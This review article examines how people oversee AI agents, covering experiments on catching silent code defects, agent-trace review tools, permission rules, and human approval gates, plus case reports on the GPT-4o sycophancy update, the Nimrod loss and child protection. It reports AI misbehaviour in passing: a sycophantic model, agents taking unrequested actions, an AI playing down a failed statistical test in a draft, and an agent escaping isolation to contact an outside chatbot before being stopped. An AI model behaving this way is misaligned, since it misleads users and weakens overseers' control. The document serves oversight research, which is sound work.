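People who give an AI agent a job usually hope that it has done the job properly, whereas red-teamers expect a model to fail. Researchers have begun to plant faults in agents' work, or pick out runs that went wrong, and count how many of the errors people catch. These experiments involve real AI oversight, although most of the participants weren't professional reviewers.

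### Wrong code that passed the checks

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the coding agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that the supplied checks caught, and one with a "silent" defect that they missed. Participants couldn't hand off their code until it passed the checks, so they could hardly overlook the first kind of defect. To find a silent defect, they had to look beyond the checks, which they knew were basic.

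One task was to add up charges and refunds for each member of a club. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily have revealed this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). They usually did some checking that nobody had required, but much of it could not have exposed the defect.

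| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Did nothing beyond the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

Lack of effort therefore does not fully explain the misses. Participants made at least some discretionary effort in 65 of the 71 cases, but they often did not know what could go wrong in that particular task. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Some reviewers in the trial of checklists for ordinary code review also lacked the knowledge to recognise a fault.

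Every participant worked with checks, so the study can't show that passing checks made anyone less careful or caused the misses. One participant did say of the example tests and the supplied checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

Comparing silent defects with visible ones doesn't settle this either, because the visible ones were also much cruder. In several tasks, they made the code return an empty result or none at all. To settle it, researchers would need to give another group the same silent defects without any checks.

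#### How long a warning lasts

A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The difference remained significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. However, they call the result suggestive, and the second figure comes from just six people.

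Four of every six tasks contained a defect, a far higher rate than most reviewers of a good coding agent would encounter. If alertness really fades after a single success, those reviewers will seldom be alert when a defect appears. The low-prevalence effect is another reason to expect them to miss it.

After seeing the results of their first three solutions, participants resolved 51.4% of silent defects in the second round, up from 27.8% in the first. They did some extra checking in about 91% of second-round cases, almost the same share as before, but recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Learning what they had missed may have helped them choose better tests, but they had also had more practice. Because everyone received the feedback, the study can't separate the two explanations.

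### Feeling thorough and being thorough

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to resolve a silent defect, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. Asking reviewers which decisions they were unsure about would therefore be an unreliable way for a company to find missed defects.

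Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. On average, they rated their checking at 4.14 out of 5 when they caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed one. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point higher on the task where they caught the defect. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't check more than people who gave themselves low ones, so a manager could learn something from a fall in one reviewer's ratings, but not from comparing reviewers.

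Even the comparison within one person needs some caution, because participants gave the ratings after they had finished, and those who had just found and fixed a bug had good reason to feel thorough. The time they spent has a similar problem. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

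Participants who resolved the defect also spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't resolve it. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases. Keystroke rate and cursor speed didn't distinguish successful reviews from unsuccessful ones. An employer that measured diligence by keyboard activity might wrongly conclude that its most careful reviewers were idle.

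Automated checks can give false reassurance too. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that coding agents built for an operator with no formal training in software. She relied on tests, monitors and other AI agents to review code she couldn't assess herself. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. The pass rate in another report left out checks that hadn't returned results.

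The operator began recreating failures on purpose to see whether the tests would catch them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. One person's experience can't show that her method led to fewer defects. But a release reviewer who sees a row of passes could reasonably ask how many checks should have run and whether anyone has seen each of them fail.

### A checklist that the system has already filled in

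The screen where people review an agent's work can also include lists. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web and records its steps in text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In one of the tasks in the first study, participants supervised the agent as it worked out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got to the right answer. Many participants found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive.

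The second study compared three ways to summarise that record. People recognised 65% of wrong answers with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 39% with a flowchart. Each format was used for different tasks, so the errors in the list's tasks may have been easier to spot. Participants took nearly nine minutes per task with the list and six and a half with the other formats. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

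For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full record. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement. The list also stated the agent's assumptions, such as, in the aquarium task, that the family lived outside Washington state. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

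| Measure | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the list did not help them catch more errors. Accuracy was slightly higher with the list only because participants rejected no correct answers, compared with two when they used the ordinary record. Participants who missed an error also felt more confident when they had used the list.

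These figures are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants. The confidence interval for accuracy ranges from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the interval for speed includes the possibility of no effect. The increase in misplaced confidence is barely distinguishable from zero.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks raised confidence. They based each tick on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. In the visual search experiments, by contrast, people had to answer "yes" or "no" for each target themselves. An AI company that wants reviewers to benefit from a list should probably leave the answers blank. A comparison of blank and completed lists would test this directly. It would also separate the effect of the ticks from that of the highlights and links, which the new interface had and the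 ordinary one lacked.

Participants often checked the parts of a task that had clear answers, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They also worried about what the agent had never looked for. One said they could check certain facts but not whether the search had been complete. A list of what the agent did does little to reveal such omissions.

### When overseers redo the work

Some reviewers ignore the role that a procedure assigns to them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading in psychology or computer science. The researchers asked them to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes to look for grading errors in two exercises with 41 answers each.

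Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They had 82 answers to check and less than 15 seconds for each. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless, bored or tired. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

After reflecting on the task, participants preferred to focus on unusual answers, extreme scores, or students who might fail because of an AI error. One participant who tried to protect students from failing had a more positive experience than others in the same group. When designing their own interface, two of the four groups left out a button to accept or reject each test. These two groups thought overseers should check a selection of the work and then finish the whole task.

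One of these two groups also proposed a "Board of Shame", where overseers could share strange or funny answers with colleagues. This would give people a reason to record things that no grading scheme had anticipated.

Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many grading errors people caught, so the workshops can't show that selective checking works better. Regrading everything might catch more errors if people had enough time. The workshops do suggest that a form with a decision for every item encourages people to treat oversight as repetitive grading, which could leave them less motivated and with less time for anything unusual.

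### Changing how people review or approve an agent's work

Two newer experiments varied the review procedure, with opposite results. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review completed tasks and judge whether the agent had succeeded. In some sessions participants saw only the ordinary chat interface, while in others they could also open a graph of the agent's steps and inspect each step's inputs and outputs.

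Participants judged the task correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%). They also remembered more of what the agent had done when they had the graph. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, such as the original instructions, the steps and the output.

However, every task in the experiment contained an error. Anyone who rejected all of them would have scored 100%, so the results don't show whether the graph helped people tell good work from bad or just made them more suspicious. The graph also differed from a rubric because it organised the evidence without telling participants which faults to look for.

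In the other experiment, a more elaborate procedure seems to have done harm. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set four standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

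| Procedure | Participants | Average requests for approval | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Decide on actions an AI refers | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Write standing rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they usually approved. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so few went ahead because of the rules alone.

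Part of the high approval rate could reflect who received the requests, because people who chose "never" had later requests refused automatically. But the group that wrote rules blocked less overreach even when those refusals are counted as blocks. Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, since the group that decided on every action received many more requests and approved fewer of the unrequested actions. People who had written rules may have felt that they had already taken care of safety, but Yan didn't test this. The procedures also differed in several ways, so the cause remains unknown.

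Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to showing that an added procedure can make people less careful. The three groups also felt about equally in control, so those with the weakest protection didn't sense that anything was wrong. However, Yan recruited extra people only for the group with rules, which weakens the random assignment. All seven unrequested actions fell within the four categories, so the experiment didn't test failures that the rules didn't mention.

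### Required decisions by a person

An experiment on AI-assisted research provides much better evidence for procedure. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out 280 social science projects, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In the main comparison, 100 projects ran without human intervention. Another 100 had to pass three "gates", where a person decided whether to accept the research question, the method for identifying cause and effect, and the paper.

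Three experts then judged whether each project was feasible, whether its causal reasoning was credible, and whether its conclusions matched its results, without knowing which system had produced it. They found critical failures in 72% of the projects without gates and 16% of those with them.

The gates don't account for all of that difference. The projects with gates also used fixed code to prepare the data and run the statistics, while in the others the AI wrote its own code. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran another 80 projects to separate the effects of the gates and the fixed code: 20 with both, 20 with neither, and 20 with each alone.

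| How the data were processed | Failures with human gates | Failures without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

Failures were less common with gates in both rows and with fixed code in both columns. Each cell has so few projects that the size of either benefit is uncertain. In the first row, for example, there were seven failures without gates and four with them.

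The failure rate also depends on how the researchers counted rejections. They recorded a person's refusal to approve a flawed paper as successful containment, not as a failure. In one project, the AI tried to estimate the effect of a rural health insurance scheme by comparing rural people with urban ones. This would work only if the two groups had been following similar trends before the scheme began, and a statistical test showed they hadn't. The AI played down the problem in early drafts, and the person at the last gate rejected the paper.

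This is a sensible way to count if the goal is to stop bad papers. But the causal reasoning wasn't credible in 35 of the 100 projects with gates, compared with 69 without them, so at least 19 of the projects with gates fell short without counting as failures. On this measure, the system with gates and fixed code roughly halved the problem, a large improvement but much smaller than the fall in the failure rate from 72% to 16%. The researchers also don't say how many sound projects the gatekeepers turned away, which matters because a gatekeeper who approved nothing would have had a failure rate of zero.

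The experiment also can't show whether the gates or the reviewers' judgment made the difference. Stopping a bad project takes both a gate where someone can stop it and a reviewer who doesn't approve everything. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long the reviewers took, what they paid attention to, or whether different people would have made the same decisions.

The gates also set when people had to decide, whereas a detailed rubric lists which faults to look for. A company could require three human decisions and leave reviewers free to object to anything, so the results support mandatory approval much more than detailed rubrics. To measure the effect of the gates themselves, researchers could give the same experts the same total time but let them intervene whenever they liked. A third group could have both the gates and a detailed rubric at each one, which would show whether the rubric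 added to the experts' judgment or narrowed it.

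## Case reports of formal reviews and the warnings they missed

At the gates in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, one person could stop a flawed paper. In larger organisations, the person who notices a problem often isn't the one who decides what to do about it. A review can fail because nobody notices a fault, or because someone notices it and the decision-makers overrule them. A better rubric might help in the first case but would do little in the second. Most of the experiments so far tested people working alone, so they couldn't separate these two causes, but inquiries into real failures sometimes can.

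### OpenAI's uneasy testers

The April 2025 update to GPT‑4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that together the changes had probably weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

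Before the launch, tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who had talked to it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and has since described this as "the wrong call".

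The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers. OpenAI's account describes broadly the same events, but the testers hadn't fully identified the fault either. Some of them were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it and the testers knew that document well. If they had been asked to check for sycophancy, they might have turned a vague discomfort into an objection that was harder to dismiss.

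So the testers were vigilant enough to sense a problem, but they recognised only part of it, and the company gave too little weight to what they noticed. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers were uneasy or whether any asked for a delay.

The episode is weak evidence that formal procedures make reviewers less vigilant, since the testers did notice something. It may even suggest the opposite, because OpenAI says it reviewed general behaviour less formally than severe risks. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and a tester's impression of the model's personality had no comparable power.

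#### How much an impression should count

OpenAI's decision not to listen is easier to criticize in hindsight than it was at the time. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, notes that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. It estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release.

A tester's unease is stronger evidence of a problem if testers rarely feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of updates are seriously sycophantic and that testers feel uneasy about 70% of these.

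| Share of other updates that also make testers uneasy | Chance that an update is sycophantic if testers are uneasy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 42% |
| 30% | 11% |
| 60% | 6% |

If a company's testers complain about most updates, the company would learn very little from another complaint. But even an 11% chance that an update is bad could justify a delay if the harm it might do far outweighs the inconvenience of a few more days of testing.

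OpenAI also had a favourable user trial to consider, but sycophantic updates can do well in such trials because people tend to like flattery. The company acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Suppose that 90% of sycophantic updates do well in a trial, compared with 60% of other updates. If the trial result is otherwise unrelated to the testers' impressions, a good result raises the chance of sycophancy in the middle row from 11% to 16%. OpenAI therefore gave more weight to the trial than to the testers' unease, even though the trial was almost useless for ruling out sycophancy.

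#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early and comment on it.

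The sycophancy tests should make the same failure easier to notice if it happens again. The promise to act on unmeasured concerns would matter more for the next failure that no test covers. It's also harder to keep, because someone will have to delay a launch even though most of the numbers are good.

### An aircraft that everyone assumed was safe

On 2 September 2006, a fire destroyed a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government. He later explained in a speech, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaked fuel.

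The Nimrod already had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 (*Normalisation of deviance*, London Review of Books). The team finished in March 2005, about 18 months before the fire.

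The safety case for the RAF Nimrod missed a fire risk. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful one would have identified it and prevented the accident. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He thought the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a "tick-box" exercise.

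The main warning in this case was the aircraft's dangerous design, which had been there for decades. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's summary of the review, also treats earlier incidents as missed warnings. Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that the team did not look hard enough. The GPT‑4o launch was quite different, because OpenAI's testers had raised a concern that someone could have acted on.

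A good record was weaker evidence than it seemed. If the yearly risk of a particular kind of disaster is constant, then at the usual 95% confidence level, 30 years without one rules out only a risk above about 10% a year. The risk may also rise as an aircraft ages. AI companies usually have much shorter records. Five launches without a serious failure would rule out only a risk above about 45% per launch.

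It is less clear that the procedure itself reduced anyone's vigilance. The assumption that the aircraft was safe was probably much older than the safety case, and engineers who believed it might not have searched any harder without the paperwork. The review is better evidence that an elaborate procedure can fail to overcome complacency. A completed safety case could also have reassured people who hadn't helped write it, much as completed disclosure checklists seemed to make Dutch auditors more lenient.

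Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them. Risktec explains that he proposed replacing them with "Risk Cases", which would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" suggests that the people responsible for the equipment should do more of the thinking. In a statement also titled *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent authority for military airworthiness.

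In a later lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) put some of the responsibility on the attitude of the people doing the work. He compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on how a person approaches it. This is close to the idea of intrinsic motivation, but a lecture can't show that better-motivated engineers would have found the hot pipe.

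### Deadlines in child protection

Of the three cases, the one closest to crowding out comes from social work. In June 2010, the British government asked Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, to review child protection in England. The review was not an immediate response to a particular crisis. At the time, social workers had to complete assessments of children within set time limits, and managers and inspectors judged the service by performance indicators.

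Munro (2011) concluded in *The Munro Review of Child Protection* that targets and indicators had "skewed attention to process" and away from whether children were getting good help. She traced the problem partly to how the country responded when a child died. Public inquiries tended to focus on professional error without examining its causes deeply enough, and many people believed that procedures could remove the uncertainty from the work. These responses produced a defensive system that put great emphasis on following rules and keeping records.

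Social workers and their managers told Munro that guidance, targets and local rules had become so extensive that they left them less time to work directly with families. The indicators measured only part of their work, so a local authority could meet its deadlines without learning whether its social workers understood the children they were assessing.

Suppose a social worker has visited a frightened child once and must finish the assessment by Friday. She thinks the child might say more on a second visit, but another visit would make the assessment late. If she completes the form on time, her record looks good and her manager can't see what she might have learned from a second visit. This is the two-task model with a fixed requirement, and it can apply even if she cares about the child as much as ever.

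Munro recommended removing the prescribed timescales because they "distort practice". She still thought timeliness mattered, but wanted it to apply to the whole process of helping a child, not only the early assessment. She also wanted the government to limit its guidance to essential rules and principles. Social workers would need better training to use their greater freedom well. Inspectors would still monitor their work, but would arrive unannounced and examine whether children had benefited.

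Her evidence that many practitioners felt constrained is stronger than her evidence that they missed more abuse. She met 250 children and young people, visited local authorities, and drew on research and a survey with around 550 responses. People who disliked the rules may have been more likely to respond. In Schnedler and Vadovic's experiments, people also said that controls reduced their motivation more than their behaviour showed when money was at stake.

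A better test would compare local authorities freed from the fixed timescales with others that kept them, and measure more than staff satisfaction. Researchers would need to know whether the freed authorities recognised more cases of abuse or neglect, how many children they wrongly judged to be at risk, and whether any children waited dangerously long. If authorities volunteered for the change, they might already have had better managers than average, so researchers would also need results from before the change.

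The pattern Munro describes could easily develop in AI review. A company that discovers a failure its review missed will naturally add a test or rubric item for it, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. Each addition may be sensible, but reviewers will have less time for open search unless the company also removes old items or allows more time for each review.

### Failures that become case reports

People usually write detailed public accounts after something has gone wrong. If a launch review caught 19 of 20 serious faults, the public might hear only about the one it missed. Some safety cases have presumably prevented fires by leading engineers to move a pipe or replace a seal, but inquiries don't investigate fires that never happened. None of these three reports includes a count of what the same procedures caught, so none can show whether those procedures did more good than harm.

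Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. We now know that the GPT‑4o testers' unease pointed to sycophancy, and that an exposed pipe mattered more than the other hazards on the Nimrod, but the people deciding at the time had to pick these signs out from many others. To judge whether a warning was strong enough to act on, an investigator would also need to see the false alarms.

OpenAI also wrote the only detailed account of its own decision. It had reason to be frank, because it needed to regain users' trust, but it also had reason to present the failure as a forgivable misjudgment. A record of testers' concerns before every launch, including the successful ones, would let outsiders check how well those concerns predicted later problems.

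### Safety cases for AI

OpenAI has since made its reviews more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's development into research, use by staff and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the model from release.

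The Japanese report also describes an agent in training that got around its isolation on 20 September 2026 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for another two and a half hours. More vigilant monitoring could have saved only a few minutes. OpenAI has since introduced a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone must still decide to give that order.

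The company is also adopting safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie each safety case to the context in which people will use the system, so a case for one use may not hold for another. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

A safety case can expose weak reasoning that a checklist would hide. A checklist for the GPT‑4o update might have included "user trial completed" and "results positive", and reviewers would have ticked both. The writer of a safety case would have had to explain why a positive trial meant the model behaved well. A critical reader could then have asked whether users would give a flattering model lower ratings. The writer would also have had to explain why the testers' unease didn't change the conclusion.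 Managers could still have overruled the testers, but they would have had to put their reasons in writing.

The main objection to a safety case is that its writer begins with the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for evidence to support it, as the Nimrod team seems to have done. An independent adviser didn't prevent that failure. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes a warning from Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

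But people can favour reassuring evidence without writing a safety case. OpenAI's managers did so in April 2025 when they gave more weight to the user trial than to their testers. A written safety case should make this bias easier to correct if its writers must state in advance what evidence would change their minds, and if a separate team has the time and information to argue against release. But it could make the bias harder to correct if it is so long and polished that readers assume somebody else has checked it.

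AI developers also have less established engineering knowledge to draw on than aircraft makers. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. To write an honest safety case for a new model, developers may therefore need to identify claims that nobody can yet support, including the claim that their tests cover every important way the model could fail.

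## Tests of review designs meant to preserve judgment

A company that can't list every way its model might fail can still decide when reviewers see the list it has, what else it asks of them, and who acts when they report something the list doesn't cover. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly in medicine, airport security and auditing.

### Judging freely before using a checklist

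One option is to have reviewers write down what they think before they open the checklist, so that it doesn't narrow their attention. A rater who has already written "why is it praising him?" about the radio reply is less likely to forget that question when she turns to accuracy and tone. This won't help much if she dislikes the job or has no time to think.

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, measured how much harm an incomplete list does. They asked 90 medical students to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. They gave some students a list of 17 possible diagnoses and told them that the correct one might be missing, as it was in half of their cases.

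| What students had | Correct final diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| No list, but instructions to write down and rank possible diagnoses | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| The same instructions and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| The same instructions and a list without it | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

The list helped a great deal when it contained the answer. When it didn't, students did slightly worse than those with no list, but the difference could be due to chance. Adjusted for case difficulty, the estimate ranges from 15 percentage points worse to 9 points better. The students in the second row are a fairer comparison because they had the same instructions without the list. They did 10 points better, but the confidence intervals overlap.

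This is one of the few experiments to separate listed from unlisted answers, and its results are consistent with a real loss but do not establish one. Students with an incomplete list ordered about as many tests as the others and took longer, so they don't seem to have stopped trying. They were also more confident than students with no list, but they were right no more often.

#### Adding the checklist afterwards

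*Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2013) tested a checklist that doctors used after they had made their own judgments. Fifteen heart specialists in training, all with at least eight years' experience of reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), interpreted 12 difficult ECGs in their own way. They then rechecked six without a list and the other six with a five-step list, which included measuring the heart rate and looking for signs of poor blood supply.

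With the list, rechecking removed 26 of the specialists' 134 errors, improving 19 interpretations and worsening four. Without it, rechecking removed only 3 of 148 errors, because eight interpretations improved and seven got worse. The researchers counted wrong diagnoses as well as missed ones, so the improvement with the list can't have come just from adding guesses. Rechecking took 63 seconds per ECG with the list and 35 without.

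This shows that the checklist is useful, but not that delaying it helps. The same specialists also used the checklist from the start on six new ECGs. Sibbald and his coauthors had expected this to disrupt the specialists' own methods and cause more errors, but the specialists made 1.08 errors per ECG, compared with 1.21 when the checklist came second and 1.58 before any recheck. Practice or easier cases may explain the low figure, since these ECGs were new and always came last.

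A company can't count on the checklist itself either. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) tested one checklist about biases in thinking and another about medical knowledge. Overall, neither reduced errors in reading ECGs, though they may have helped novices.

In a larger experiment on timing, *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) gave 190 medical students, residents and physicians access to Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses. A random half used it when they knew little more than the patient's main complaint, and the rest used it after reading the whole case. The correct diagnosis appeared in 30% of the late group's final lists of diagnoses and 25% of the early group's.

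Late users did better, possibly only because they could give the program more information. Both groups had written down their own ideas first, so the experiment can't show what that step contributes. It does suggest that raters should read a whole conversation before a tool gives them a list of likely faults.

An AI company could easily test the free judgment by asking a random half of its raters to write one sentence about their concerns before they see the rubric. It would then compare how often each half reports planted faults that the rubric leaves out. Even 20 seconds per reply would add more than two hours to a day of 400 replies, so the company might ask for the sentence on only some of them.

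### Scoring the parts before the whole

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony recommend nearly the opposite order in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), delaying the overall verdict. They argue that people form an impression early, look for facts that confirm it, and change it too slowly. A rater who likes the warm opening of the radio reply may judge the rest more kindly.

Decision-makers first agree on a few qualities that matter. They rate each one separately, using only the evidence about that quality, and discuss the overall decision once they have all the ratings. They can stop early if they find a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud at a company they want to buy.

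The idea goes back to 1956, when Kahneman worked on interviews for the Israeli army. Interviewers had been giving recruits one overall rating, which predicted their later performance poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits instead, including punctuality and sociability, and a simple average of the scores predicted performance better. An intuitive prediction was also useful when the interviewer made it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

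That result is about choosing soldiers. As evidence for the full protocol, Kahneman and colleagues cite a venture capital firm whose members said it saved time and had improved several decisions, but they expect measurable effects to take years. They think the extra work is small. The greater obstacle may be resistance from executives who are used to trusting their instincts. Simon and colleagues found, in work with auditors, that splitting a judgment can also make a danger seem smaller.

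The two orders protect against different mistakes, and a company can combine them, though none of these studies tested the combination. A reviewer would first note anything that bothers her, without judging the model overall. She would then score the rubric, reread her notes, and only then give an overall verdict. The early notes should preserve concerns the rubric might lead her to overlook, while delaying the verdict makes a first impression less likely to affect the scores.

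### Planting faults for reviewers to find

Because real threats are rare, airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag and then gets feedback, and the airport records how many of these planted threats each screener catches. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports, screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they return to the job.

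Seeded failures, which are faults planted in the work under review, mainly address the rarity of real failures, because people miss fewer targets when targets appear more often. They could also encourage raters to look for problems the rubric doesn't list, if scoring the listed items has diverted effort from that search. An employer can't normally measure this searching, but it can if the rubric omits some of the planted faults. A rater who knows this has a reason to keep looking after she has scored accuracy and tone.

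#### Whether people learn to find only the planted faults

Familiar test images can make screeners look better than they are. The University at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005) describes experiments in which detection improved while the same targets were repeated, then fell sharply when new targets from the same categories replaced them. British aviation security had seen the same pattern among working screeners. The psychologist David Smith and his colleagues recommended tests in which targets almost never repeat, and the US Transportation Security Administration responded by enlarging its image libraries and planning regular additions.

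Some of the learning does carry over to new targets, however. In McCarley, Kramer and colleagues' *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, 16 young adults searched X-ray images of bags for knives. They saw the same four knives for four sessions and four different ones in the fifth. Their hit rate rose from 71% to 80% with practice and dropped to 76% with the new knives, so they kept a little over half of the gain. False alarms stayed at 4% to 5%.

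Eye tracking showed that practice made participants better at recognising a knife once they had looked at it, but no more likely to look at it. Planted faults may therefore teach reviewers what a fault looks like without making them search more thoroughly.

The unfamiliar targets were still knives, and the participants knew to look for knives. A similar test for someone rating AI replies would be a new reply that flatters a different delusion. A kind of failure that nobody had ever planted would be a much harder test, and these experiments provide little evidence about it.

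#### Making the test realistic

Planted faults can also look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from a European airport, and 34% of the images were rated unrealistic. Some showed a weapon that seemed to pass through another object. Others showed a threat in an implausible hiding place, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images in which the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

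Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted threats, but the researchers think such figures probably overstate how many real threats they would catch. A screener might start searching for signs of editing instead of weapons. Similarly, raters might spot a planted reply because its style changes halfway through. A company could avoid this by using real failures from earlier models, or by changing as little as possible in a genuine reply.

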